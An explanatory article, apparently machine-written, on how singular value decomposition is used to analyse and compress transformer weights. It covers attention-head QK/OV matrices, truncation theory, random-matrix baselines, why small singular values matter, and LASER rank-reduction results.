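# Singular value decomposition in mechanistic interpretability: low-rank structure, superposition and pruning

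## What is a singular value decomposition, and how does it apply to a transformer?

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simple terms. Each term takes the part of the input that lies along one direction, scales it, and produces an output along a corresponding output direction. Every matrix has an SVD. The terms are ordered from largest to smallest, so the first few often approximate the whole matrix well. This is why statisticians use the SVD to find the main patterns in a table of data and engineers use it to compress images.

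A trained language model consists mostly of matrices. Training sets their entries, so people have to work out afterwards what the matrices do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the computations inside such networks, and some of them use the SVD to split a model's matrices into pieces small enough to study. Others use the SVD to shrink models by dropping the terms with the smallest singular values.

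### The parts of a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector for each one. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of this research still uses, the vector has 768 entries. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the start of a "residual stream", a running vector at each token position. Every layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, then adds its result to the stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added.

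Each layer has a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The heads work in parallel and move information between token positions. GPT-2 small has twelve layers with twelve heads each. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by an input matrix to get 3,072 numbers, one per "neuron", passes each number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by an output matrix to get back to 768 entries. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into one score, or logit, for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and the model predicts the next token from those scores.

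Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no "privileged basis". If you rotate the stream and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, the model behaves exactly as before, so there is no reason to expect an individual entry of the stream to mean anything by itself. MLP neurons do have a privileged basis, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Interpreting the stream therefore requires finding meaningful directions in it. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD*, a tutorial for interpretability researchers, presents the SVD as one way to look for them.

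### The QK and OV matrices of an attention head

An attention head has four weight matrices. The residual stream at position $i$ is a column vector $x_i$ of $d_{\text{model}}$ numbers. The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ each map $x_i$ to a vector of $d_{\text{head}}$ numbers, and $W_O$ maps a vector of $d_{\text{head}}$ numbers back to $d_{\text{model}}$ numbers. In GPT-2 small, $d_{\text{model}}$ is 768 and $d_{\text{head}}$ is 64.

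The head first decides where to attend. It computes a query $W_Q x_i$ for the current position and a key $W_K x_j$ for each position $j$ up to and including the current one, and takes their dot product:

$$(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top \, W_Q^\top W_K \, x_j = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j .$$

After division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, a softmax turns these scores into positive attention weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one over $j$. The head then fetches $W_V x_j$ from each position, averages with those weights, and writes the result back through $W_O$:

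$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j .$$

An attention head's four matrices act only in pairs. The head uses the QK matrix, $W_{QK}$, to score which tokens to attend to, and the OV matrix, $W_{OV}$, to set what it copies from them.

It makes sense to analyse the products rather than their factors, because different factors can produce the same head. For any invertible 64 by 64 matrix $M$, replacing $W_V$ with $M W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O M^{-1}$ leaves the head's function unchanged, because $M$ and $M^{-1}$ cancel in the product $W_{OV}$. This replacement generally changes the SVD of $W_V$ but not that of $W_{OV}$, so the SVD of $W_{OV}$ at least describes something the head does.

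In GPT-2 small, the QK and OV matrices of each head are 768 by 768, but neither can have rank above 64. In the OV matrix, $W_V$ turns a vector into 64 numbers, and $W_O$ uses them as coefficients for its 64 columns. Every output is a combination of those columns, so the outputs fill a subspace of at most 64 dimensions, which is what a rank of at most 64 means. The QK matrix has the same limit because it is also a product of two matrices with an inner dimension of 64. Since the residual stream has 768 dimensions, each head's OV matrix maps every vector in a subspace of at least 704 dimensions to zero.

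This limit comes from the architecture, so it would hold for random weights too. One has to measure how many of the 64 available dimensions a trained head actually uses.

In practice, models keep the factors of these products separate. $W_{OV}$ has 589,824 entries, while its two factors have 98,304 together, and Elhage and colleagues call the multiplied-out version "horribly inefficient". The SVD can also be computed without forming $W_{OV}$. One can factor $W_O = Q_1 R_1$ and $W_V^\top = Q_2 R_2$, where $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ have orthonormal columns, take the SVD of the 64 by 64 matrix $R_1 R_2^\top$, and multiply its left singular vectors by $Q_1$ and its right singular vectors by $Q_2$.

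MLP layers have no comparable bottleneck. Their input and output matrices can each have rank 768. A nonlinear function sits between them, so they can't be merged into one matrix, and researchers decompose each separately.

### Reading, scaling and writing

For a matrix $W$ of rank $r$, the SVD is

$$W = U \Sigma V^\top = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top .$$

The columns $u_k$ of $U$ have length one and lie at right angles to one another, and so do the columns $v_k$ of $V$. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ are the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r > 0$. What the formula means becomes clearer when $W$ acts on a vector:

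$$W x = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, (v_k \cdot x)\, u_k .$$

Each term, or singular component, measures how much of $x$ lies along $v_k$, scales that amount by $\sigma_k$, and outputs the result along $u_k$. Because the $v_k$ are orthogonal, an input that lies exactly along $v_3$ activates only the third component.

One can find the components greedily. The first input direction, $v_1$, is the unit vector that $W$ stretches the most; the length of $W v_1$ is $\sigma_1$, and its direction is $u_1$. Each later $v_i$ is the unit vector that $W$ stretches the most among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and the process stops when $W$ maps everything that remains to zero. The output directions are perpendicular too, and *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* gives a short argument for this. If $W v_1$ and $W v_2$ were not perpendicular, turning $v_1$ slightly towards or away from $v_2$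 would make its image longer, so $v_1$ would not have been the most-stretched vector.

The same tutorial compares singular components with MLP neurons. A neuron also has a direction it reads (its row of the input matrix) and a direction it writes (its column of the output matrix), but it applies a nonlinear function in between. A typical MLP also has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so the neurons' directions cannot all be perpendicular, whereas singular directions always are. Perpendicular directions are easy to work with, but the decomposition imposes them, and the model itself may not organise information that way.

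For an OV matrix, $v_k$ is a direction that the head looks for in the token it attends to, and $u_k$ is what it adds to the stream at the current position. A QK matrix is a slightly odd case, because it has a token on each side:

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j).$$

In the QK matrix, both singular vectors, $u_k$ and $v_k$, are directions the head reads from the residual stream. The component adds to the attention score when the current token's projection onto $u_k$ and the attended token's projection onto $v_k$ have the same sign. The head writes to the residual stream only through the OV matrix.

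All of this assumes column vectors and a matrix that acts as $Wx$, so that $v$ is the input direction and $u$ is the output direction. Many papers use row vectors and write $xW$ instead, including *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) and *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025), which decomposes attention heads and MLPs into singular directions. In their notation the OV matrix is $W_V W_O$, the transpose of the one above, so $u$ is the input direction and $v$ is the output direction. The same swap applies to the MLP matrices. The QK matrix is the same in both notations, with $u$ on the side of the current token. A reader who carries a "left singular vector" from one paper to another without checking the convention can easily mistake a head's input direction for its output direction.

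### A worked example

A 2 by 2 matrix is enough to show every step:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 20 \\ 20 & 25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared length of $Wx$ is $x^\top W^\top W x$, so the most-stretched direction is the top eigenvector of $W^\top W$. The eigenvalues are 45 and 5, with eigenvectors along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. The singular values are their square roots, $\sigma_1 = \sqrt{45} \approx 6.71$ and $\sigma_2 = \sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, and the read directions are

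$$v_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,\,1), \qquad v_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,\,-1).$$

Applying $W$ to each one and dividing by the singular value gives the write directions:

$$u_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{10}}(1,\,3), \qquad u_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{10}}(3,\,-1).$$

Multiplied out, the two components add up to the original matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 4.5 & 4.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -1.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

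The usual measure of a matrix's size is its squared Frobenius norm, the sum of its squared entries. Here that is $9 + 16 + 25 = 50$. It always equals the sum of the squared singular values, here $45 + 5$, so the first component alone accounts for 90% of it.

Singular values generally differ from eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of this $W$ are 3 and 5, and its eigenvectors, along $(1,-2)$ and $(0,1)$, are not perpendicular. An eigenvector is an input whose output lies along the same line, whereas a singular component can read along one line and write along a different one. Eigenvalues are more useful for some questions, such as which heads copy tokens, meaning that attending to a token raises that token's own score. To find these heads, Elhage and colleagues looked for positive eigenvalues in the full map from input tokens through the OV matrix to output scores. By that measure, 10 of the 12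 heads in a one-layer model were copying. They cautioned that the measure is not proof, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some attended tokens. Singular values alone can't distinguish a head that copies from one that suppresses, because $W$ and $-W$ have the same singular values. Telling the two apart requires comparing each $u_k$ with its $v_k$.

### What truncation makes optimal

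Truncation means keeping some of the components and dropping the rest, usually the smallest. The result that justifies it is the Eckart–Young theorem, after Carl Eckart and Gale Young, who published it in 1936. Let $W_k$ be the sum of the first $k$ components. Then no matrix $B$ of rank $k$ or less comes closer to $W$ than $W_k$ does:

$$\lVert W - B \rVert_F^2 \;\ge\; \lVert W - W_k \rVert_F^2 = \sigma_{k+1}^2 + \dots + \sigma_r^2 .$$

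$W_k$ is also a best choice under the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector. Its error is then $\sigma_{k+1}$. To see that no other matrix $B$ of rank at most $k$ does better, note that $B$ sends a subspace of at least $n-k$ dimensions to zero, where $n$ is the dimension of the input. That subspace shares some unit vector $x$ with the $(k+1)$-dimensional span of $v_1, \dots, v_{k+1}$, because their dimensions add up to more than $n$. Then $(W-B)x = Wx$, and $W$ stretches every unit vector in the span by at least $\sigma_{k+1}$, so the error of $B$ is at least $\sigma_{k+1}$.

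In the example, the best rank-one approximation is the matrix with rows $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(4.5, 4.5)$, and its squared error is 5 out of 50.

The theorem minimises error in the weights, but someone running the model cares about error in the layer's outputs on the inputs it actually receives, and in the model's predictions. Suppose that every input to the example matrix is a multiple of $(1,-1)$. The full matrix sends $(1,-1)$ to $(3,-1)$, but the optimal rank-one approximation sends it to $(0,0)$. The approximation therefore loses the entire output despite keeping 90% of the squared weights. The discarded component, with the other 10%, would have reproduced the output exactly.

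If the inputs are equally spread out in every direction, with no correlations between coordinates, the average squared output error is proportional to the squared Frobenius error, so plain truncation gives the smallest average squared output error of any matrix of that rank. Real activations in a language model are far from meeting this condition, which is why some compression methods use sample data to decide what to drop.

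Two papers may also report the SVD of the same attention head but have decomposed different matrices. Before a layer reads the stream, the model normalises it, which includes a learned rescaling of each coordinate. Elhage and colleagues fold everything in this step except the division by the vector's overall scale into the neighbouring weights. Ahmad and colleagues also fold in the biases (constants that a layer adds), by giving every input an extra entry that always equals one. Each choice changes the matrix, and therefore its singular vectors, without changing the model's function. With the biases included, an OV matrix of GPT-2 small can even have rank 65.

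### Where singular vectors are not unique

*Singular value decomposition*, a textbook chapter by Driscoll and Braun, states that the singular values of a matrix are unique but the singular vectors are not. This complicates interpretability, because people look for meaning in the vectors.

The milder problem is that the signs of the singular vectors are ambiguous. Flipping the signs of both $u_k$ and $v_k$ leaves the product $\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$ unchanged, while flipping only one reverses what the component does. The software chooses between the two valid versions arbitrarily. Bro, Acar and Kolda (2008), in *Resolving the sign ambiguity in the singular value decomposition*, warned that this ambiguity can significantly affect how people interpret their results, and proposed a way to fix the sign. In a language model, a flip turns a list of the tokens that $u_k$ most promotes into a list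 of the tokens it most suppresses. Both lists describe the same component, which writes along $+u_k$ when the input's dot product with $v_k$ is positive and along $-u_k$ when it is negative. The decomposition therefore determines the line on which each vector lies, and which direction along one line is paired with which direction along the other.

Equal singular values cause a worse problem, because they determine only the plane that the corresponding singular vectors span, not the individual vectors. If $\sigma_1 = \sigma_2$, rotating $v_1$ and $v_2$ by any angle within their plane, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ by the same angle within theirs, gives another valid SVD.

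Exact ties are rare in trained weights, but near-ties behave almost as badly. Compare

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.99 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Two matrices can both have singular values 1.01 and 0.99, and differ by no more than 0.01 in any entry, while the singular vectors of one lie along the coordinate axes and those of the other lie at 45 degrees to them. A one per cent change in the weights, which a slightly longer training run could easily produce, is then enough to turn the vectors as far as they can go. The angle through which noise can turn a singular vector depends roughly on the size of the noise divided by the gap to the nearest other singular value, so a component is stable if its value is far from the others. Where a head has many similar singular values in a row, the span of the whole group may be stable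 while each vector in it is close to arbitrary, and any interpretation of a single vector deserves suspicion. If truncation cuts through such a group, the choice of which directions survive is also partly arbitrary.

### Features and superposition

Interpretability researchers hope to find features in these directions. The term is hard to define, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) considers three working definitions without fully committing to any of them. Loosely, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as that a word is plural or that the text is in French. Researchers commonly assume that each feature $i$ has its own direction $d_i$, a unit vector in the space of activations, and that the activation vector is a sum $\sum_i a_i d_i$, where $a_i$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present.

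A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another. It has room for vastly more that are nearly so. Superposition is the use of that extra room: the model represents more features than it has dimensions, and accepts that their directions overlap. The cost is interference. Reading feature $i$ by taking the dot product with its direction gives

$$d_i \cdot \sum_j a_j d_j = a_i + \sum_{j \ne i} a_j\, (d_i \cdot d_j),$$

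and the second term is an error that comes from every other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to $d_i$. If most features are absent most of the time, few of these terms are non-zero at once and the error can stay tolerable.

Overlap between features also affects the weights. When a matrix's input and output both hold features in superposition, the effective weight from one feature to another, $d_{\text{out}}^\top W d_{\text{in}}$, can be non-zero even though that connection serves no purpose in the model. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) suggest in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that these accidental weights may be the main obstacle to understanding a model's circuits as a whole, though they call the results of this informal note very preliminary. The SVD does not by itself separate accidental weights from those that matter. It also returns at most 64 read directions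 for an attention head in GPT-2 small, all at right angles, so if the head responds to several hundred overlapping features, most singular vectors must be mixtures of them.

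## How close to low rank are trained weights, and are the small singular values noise?

When researchers call a transformer low rank, they can mean any of three things. The QK and OV matrices of an attention head have limited rank by design. Training may also leave a weight matrix with a few large singular values and many small ones. And the activations that pass through a layer may occupy only a few of the available dimensions. Evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

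Apart from zeros that the architecture forces, a trained weight matrix almost never has a singular value of exactly zero, so its exact rank is usually as high as the architecture allows. The open question is how many of the values are large enough to matter. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) cites Yu and Wu (2023), who found that the features (activations) in transformers are often low rank while the weights are not.

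The 2 by 2 matrix in the earlier worked example has rank two, but a layer that receives only multiples of $(1,-1)$ uses just one dimension of it. *Revealing the Utilized Rank of Subspaces of Learning in Neural Networks* (2024) measures this effect in image classifiers. If $P$ projects onto the subspace that a layer's inputs occupy, then $WP$ and $W$ give the same output on all of those inputs, but $WP$ may have a much lower rank. Real inputs rarely stay exactly inside a small subspace, so the method searches for the smallest one that keeps the loss of accuracy acceptable. Unlike the rank of $W$, the result depends on the dataset.

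### Two formulas for effective rank

A common measure of effective rank counts the components needed to reach a chosen share $\tau$ of the squared singular values:

$$r_\tau = \min\Big\{k : \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_r^2} \ge \tau\Big\}.$$

Roy and Vetterli (2007) proposed another that needs no threshold. Divide each singular value by their sum, treat the results as probabilities, and take the exponential of their entropy:

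$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \operatorname{erank}(W) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

By this formula, a matrix with $k$ equal nonzero singular values has an effective rank of exactly $k$. If those $k$ values are unequal, the effective rank is less than $k$.

A matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1 has rank 4. The squares are 16, 4, 1 and 1, so the first two components hold 20/22, or 91%, of the total. The effective rank is therefore 2 at a threshold of 90% and 3 at a threshold of 95%. For the entropy measure, the $p_i$ are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which gives an effective rank of about 3.4. Using squared values in the entropy formula instead gives about 2.3. Small singular values count for more when they aren't squared, so two papers can report very different effective ranks for the same matrix.

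### The spectrum of a random matrix

A spectrum that decays isn't necessarily a sign of learning, because random matrices have decaying spectra too. Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out in 1967 what to expect. Let $W$ be a large matrix with $m$ rows and $n \ge m$ columns, whose entries are independent with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. Its singular values then fill the range between

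$$\nu_- = s(\sqrt{n} - \sqrt{m}) \quad\text{and}\quad \nu_+ = s(\sqrt{n} + \sqrt{m}),$$

with density

$$P(\nu) = \frac{1}{\pi s^2 m\, \nu}\sqrt{(\nu_+^2 - \nu^2)(\nu^2 - \nu_-^2)} .$$

The singular values of a square random matrix range from zero to $2s\sqrt{n}$, and their density is a quarter of an ellipse. Integrating the density shows that the largest tenth of the singular values account for about 31% of the sum of squares, and roughly the largest half account for 90%. A square trained matrix in which half of the components account for 90% is therefore no closer to low rank, by this measure, than a random one.

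The range of a random matrix's singular values depends heavily on its shape. A random matrix with the dimensions of an MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, 768 by 3,072, has singular values between about $27.7s$ and $83.1s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of its entries. The smallest is a third of the largest, so none are near zero. If a trained matrix of this shape has singular values near zero, randomness alone doesn't explain them.

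An attention head's QK matrix needs a different baseline because it is a product of two factors. The blog post *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* compares GPT-2's heads with products of random $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which have 64 non-zero singular values and a gap between the smallest of these and zero. The formula above puts the singular values of each random 64 by 768 factor between about $19.7s$ and $35.7s$, so the largest non-zero singular value of the product is at most about 3.3 times the smallest. An untrained head would therefore weight all 64 of its dimensions fairly evenly.

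The Marchenko–Pastur law describes only the singular values. Rotating a random matrix changes its singular vectors but not its singular values, so training could in principle store information in the vectors without changing the values. So a departure from the law is good evidence that training changed a matrix, but agreement is much weaker evidence that it didn't.

### Measured spectra

Alpaydın (2026), in *HalfNet*, trained a network with 64 hidden units on handwritten digits and decomposed its 784 by 64 input matrix. The top nine singular directions held 60% of the sum of squared singular values, and the top 17 held 80%. In a random matrix of that shape, the top nine could hold no more than about 23%. Training therefore concentrated the spectrum considerably, though the other 47 directions still held a fifth of the total. Language models may not behave the same way, since the pixels in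 digit images are strongly correlated.

For language models the measurements are more scattered. Staats and colleagues compared the singular values of weight matrices with the Marchenko–Pastur law in BERT (an early language model from Google), the 410-million-parameter version of Pythia (a family of models released with checkpoints from throughout training) and Llama-3.1-8B. They decomposed each layer's whole query matrix, with all heads stacked together, so the limit on a single head's rank didn't apply. In all three models, the query matrices had singular values well above the range the law predicts for random matrices. The singular values of the attention-output matrices, which stack the heads' $W_O$ matrices, stayed much closer to that range.

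When a matrix has a few unusually large singular values, fewer components are needed to reach a given share of the total. This fits the results of *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025), which used an optimiser to choose how many components to keep in each matrix. The optimiser cut the query and key matrices, and the earlier layers, most heavily, and left the MLP matrices mostly uncompressed.

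The pattern with depth is less clear. In *SARA* (2024), the number of singular values needed to reach a fixed threshold in the query and value matrices falls until about the eighth layer and then rises. *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) reports that the MLP matrices of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, have lower effective rank by Roy and Vetterli's measure in later layers than in earlier ones. These results concern different matrices and measures, so they don't contradict each other, but they don't support a general rule that deeper layers have lower rank. Superposition can flatten a spectrum, because many overlapping features may together use every available dimension.

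### Why training concentrates the spectrum

The best-understood explanation comes from deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrices with no nonlinear functions between them. A two-layer linear network computes $W_2 W_1 x$. It can represent only functions that a single matrix could, but gradient descent adjusts the two factors separately, which changes how the network learns. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the equations describing this learning in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*.

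They start from the matrix of correlations between the inputs and the target outputs, and take its SVD. Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and that the initial weights are small and line up with the singular directions. Each singular component of the data then evolves on its own. Let $g$ be the component's singular value, which is the gain the network should learn, and let $c$ and $d$ be its current strengths in the two layers, so that the network's gain is $a = cd$. The squared error is $\tfrac12(g - cd)^2$, and gradient descent gives

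$$\frac{dc}{dt} = d\,(g - cd), \qquad \frac{dd}{dt} = c\,(g - cd).$$

If the two layers start with equal strengths, they stay equal, and

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(g - a).$$

The gain grows in proportion to itself, so it barely moves at first, then climbs exponentially at a rate of $2g$, and levels off at $g$. To reach half of its final value from a starting value $a_0$ it needs

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2g}\ln\frac{g - a_0}{a_0}.$$

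The network learns the components one after another, from strongest to weakest. With $a_0 = 0.001$, a component with $g = 4$ reaches half its final strength at $t \approx 1.0$, and a component with $g = 1$ does so at $t \approx 3.5$. When the strong component is half learned, the weak one has reached less than 1% of its final strength.

Depth causes this. A single matrix trained on the same data follows $da/dt = g - a$, and if it starts at zero, all its components reach half their target values at the same time. In the two-layer network, stopping training early leaves a few large singular values and many that have hardly changed. With enough training, the weak components also reach their targets, and any remaining concentration comes from the data.

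Transformers break most of the theory's assumptions, because they are nonlinear, their inputs are correlated, and their initial weights are large enough for a random bulk to survive training. Still, Pythia's checkpoints show something similar. Staats and colleagues compared the read directions of its weight matrices with the main directions of its activations. After 1,000 of 143,000 updates, the largest singular directions in a middle layer had already begun to line up with the activations in every type of matrix. The smallest directions in the MLP matrices did so only late in training. The theory explains the early alignment of the large values, but it doesn't obviously explain the late alignment of the small ones. Components in the theory start near zero and grow, whereas many of these small values lie below the random range.

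Rank also depends on the architecture. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Learning Dynamics* (Jha and Reagen, 2025) tracked the spectra of query-key matrices throughout pretraining, for ordinary attention and for variants that compress keys and values to save memory. NYU's *Random matrix analysis reveals capacity bottlenecks in transformer multi-head attention* reports that the normalised rank collapsed after five layers with ordinary attention but stayed above 60% in every layer with one of the compressed variants.

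### What lies outside the random range

Staats and colleagues then tested whether the singular values outside the Marchenko–Pastur range carry information. For each layer, they collected activations on ordinary text and computed the covariance matrix's eigenvectors $f_j$, the directions along which the activations vary independently. They scored each read direction $v_k$ by its best match, $\max_j (v_k \cdot f_j)$. A random direction in 768 dimensions would typically score a little over 0.1.

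In an MLP input matrix of BERT, singular values lay both above and below the random range. The read directions at both ends of the spectrum scored over 0.5, and those in between scored considerably lower. Pythia's MLP matrices looked similar in the layer that the paper examines most closely. In the same layer of Pythia and Llama, the query, key and value matrices had large outliers with high scores, and the attention-output matrices had neither. Llama's MLP input matrices had informative small singular values, but its MLP output matrix hardly matched the activations at all. The pattern differed somewhat in a later layer of Pythia, where the attention-output matrix matched the activations at its largest singular values and the MLP output matrix no longer matched them at its smallest.

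A good match shows that the weights have adapted to the data, but it doesn't show that the model needs them. The score takes the best match among all the eigenvectors, including those along which the activations hardly vary. So the more direct evidence is what happens on removal. Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each Pythia matrix into ten equal groups, set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type, and measured perplexity on a corpus of books. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.)

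Removing the largest tenth of singular values did serious damage in every type of matrix. In the query, key and value matrices, the damage shrank steadily from the largest group to the smallest. The attention-output matrices tolerated most removals. In the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth hurt more than removing groups from the middle of the spectrum. The abstract of the later conference version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports more generally that removing values outside the random range raises perplexity far more than removing values from the bulk.

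### How a small singular value can matter

Part of the answer lies in the inputs. Removing component $k$ from a matrix adds

$$\sigma_k^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[(v_k \cdot x)^2\big]$$

to the average squared error of the layer's output, and because the write directions are perpendicular, the errors from several removed components simply add up. Ranking by $\sigma_k$ alone ignores the second factor. In a random matrix of the shape of GPT-2 small's MLP input, the smallest singular value is a third of the largest, so if the activations have nine times the mean square along its read direction, the smallest component contributes as much to the output as the largest.

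Staats and colleagues add that this is most likely in non-square matrices. In a square matrix, many singular values start near zero, and most of those directions stay negligible. In a non-square matrix, all the singular values start well above zero, so training can shrink one relative to the others and leave it small but precisely tuned. Attention heads can also carry a signal through components with small singular values.

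Output error isn't the whole story either, because some errors matter more to the prediction than others. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, studied this at the very end of the model, where no later layer can compensate. A direction of the final residual stream has a small singular value in the unembedding if moving along it changes the logits little, counting all the tokens in the vocabulary equally. But the model's prediction depends almost entirely on the few tokens that are plausible in context. If the logits change by small amounts $\delta_t$, and $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$, then the change in the predicted distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is approximately

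$$\frac12 \sum_{t < t'} p_t\, p_{t'}\, (\delta_t - \delta_{t'})^2 .$$

Suppose two words each have a probability of 50%. Raising one logit by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 changes the probabilities to 73% and 27%. The same change to the logits of two very unlikely words has almost no effect on the probabilities.

Xu tested ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models with up to eight billion parameters. Changes along the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, but on average altered the predictions and the loss several times as much. These directions carried a large share of the difference between the two leading candidates for the next token. In every model, deleting the 5, 10 or 20% of directions with the smallest singular values raised the loss more than deleting the same number of random directions.

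The results varied a lot between documents. The smallest directions had a larger total effect on the prediction than random ones in only 47 to 68% of documents, depending on the model, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss. Xu also cites studies in which removing these directions at the final layer barely changed the ranking of the top tokens or the accuracy on tasks, so a benchmark that counts only right answers can easily miss this kind of damage.

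### LASER

An earlier method from Sharma, Ash and Misra, layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), replaces one weight matrix in one layer of a trained model with a truncated version, without retraining. On some tasks, the modified model answered far more questions correctly than the original, which seems to conflict with the result above.

A LASER intervention has three settings: the type of matrix, the layer, and the fraction $\rho$ of the maximum rank to keep. In the main experiments, Sharma and colleagues searched over the input and output matrices of every MLP, with seven values of $\rho$ from 0.9 down to 0.01. GPT-J has 28 layers, so this gave 392 candidates per task. They chose the candidate with the highest accuracy on 20% of each dataset and reported its accuracy on the other 80%. The tasks included recalling facts (CounterFact, WikidataQA), judging claims true or false (FEVER, TruthfulQA)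 and guessing a person's gender or profession from a short biography (Bios).

| Accuracy (%) | GPT-J | GPT-J with LASER | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B with LASER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 13.1 | 24.0 | 35.6 | 37.6 |
| HotPotQA | 19.6 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 17.2 |
| FEVER | 50.2 | 56.2 | 59.3 | 64.5 |
| Bios Gender | 70.9 | 97.5 | 75.5 | 88.4 |
| Bios Profession | 75.6 | 82.1 | 85.0 | 86.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 54.9 | 55.6 | 50.5 | 56.2 |
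| Epistemic Reasoning | 37.1 | 38.3 | 44.8 | 63.4 |
| WikidataQA | 51.8 | 65.9 | 59.5 | 62.0 |

Accuracy rose in 22 of 24 combinations of model and task, counting those with RoBERTa, a smaller model whose average gain was 3.3 points. For GPT-J, the search usually selected an MLP input matrix in a late layer and kept 1% of its rank, about 40 of 4,096 components. That is far below the matrix's effective rank, so the method also removed components that were not close to zero. The best layer varied from task to task. Truncating early MLP layers made GPT-J worse at CounterFact, and truncating attention matrices had little effect.

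Sharma and colleagues looked for an explanation in the facts that GPT-J recovered, which were mostly ones that appear rarely in its training data. Before the intervention, the model tended to answer questions about them with a common word like "the" or "of". When they kept only the components with small singular values, the model produced either common words or wrong answers of the right kind, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue. They suggest that the matrix encodes several conflicting answers, which combine to produce a generic word when all components are present, and that truncation removes the competing answers.

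A later paper, *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024), supports the part about generic words. It finds that where LASER corrects an answer, the full model often predicts a generic word. It studies how feed-forward layers come to favour such words during training, while the answer has to be inferred from the context. This would mean that what LASER removes is not noise, because it helps predict ordinary text even though it interferes on these tasks.

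Some of the original paper's checks are also evidence against a special role for small singular values. Setting the smallest individual weights to zero, without using SVD, gave a similar improvement on CounterFact. Deleting the chosen matrix entirely could also work better than leaving it intact, though not as well as truncating it. Much of the benefit seems to come from weakening a particular layer.

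Several of the gains may reflect how the model picks a label more than what it knows. On Epistemic Reasoning, which has two possible answers, RoBERTa and GPT-J both start at 37.1%. In *Compress to Impress*, Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025) reran LASER on GPT-J and chose the settings with 100 random examples instead of the first 20% of the data. Accuracy on this task rose from 38.3% to 62.6%, and other variants of their method reached 62.9%. Since 37.1 and 62.9 add up to 100, this suggests that the model went from always giving one answer to always giving the other. The accuracy figures can't prove this, but they're hard to read as improved reasoning. With the same change of examples, accuracy on FEVER fell from 56.2% to 50.4%, which removed almost all of LASER's gain on that task.

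Sreeram and colleagues attribute the gains largely to matching the prompt format of a task and to removing overfitting. Their study isn't an independent replication, because Sharma is one of its authors and its comparison figures for LASER come from the 2023 paper. Other groups have found similar results on narrow tasks. In *Eigenpruning* (2024), Vergara-Browne, Soto and Aizawa removed selected singular values from Microsoft's Phi-2 and raised its accuracy on a small synthetic multiplication task from 13.75% to 97.50%. LASER does poorly as a general way to shrink a model, though. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) found that it degrades performance substantially more than methods that use sample data or fine-tuning.

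### Do the two results conflict?

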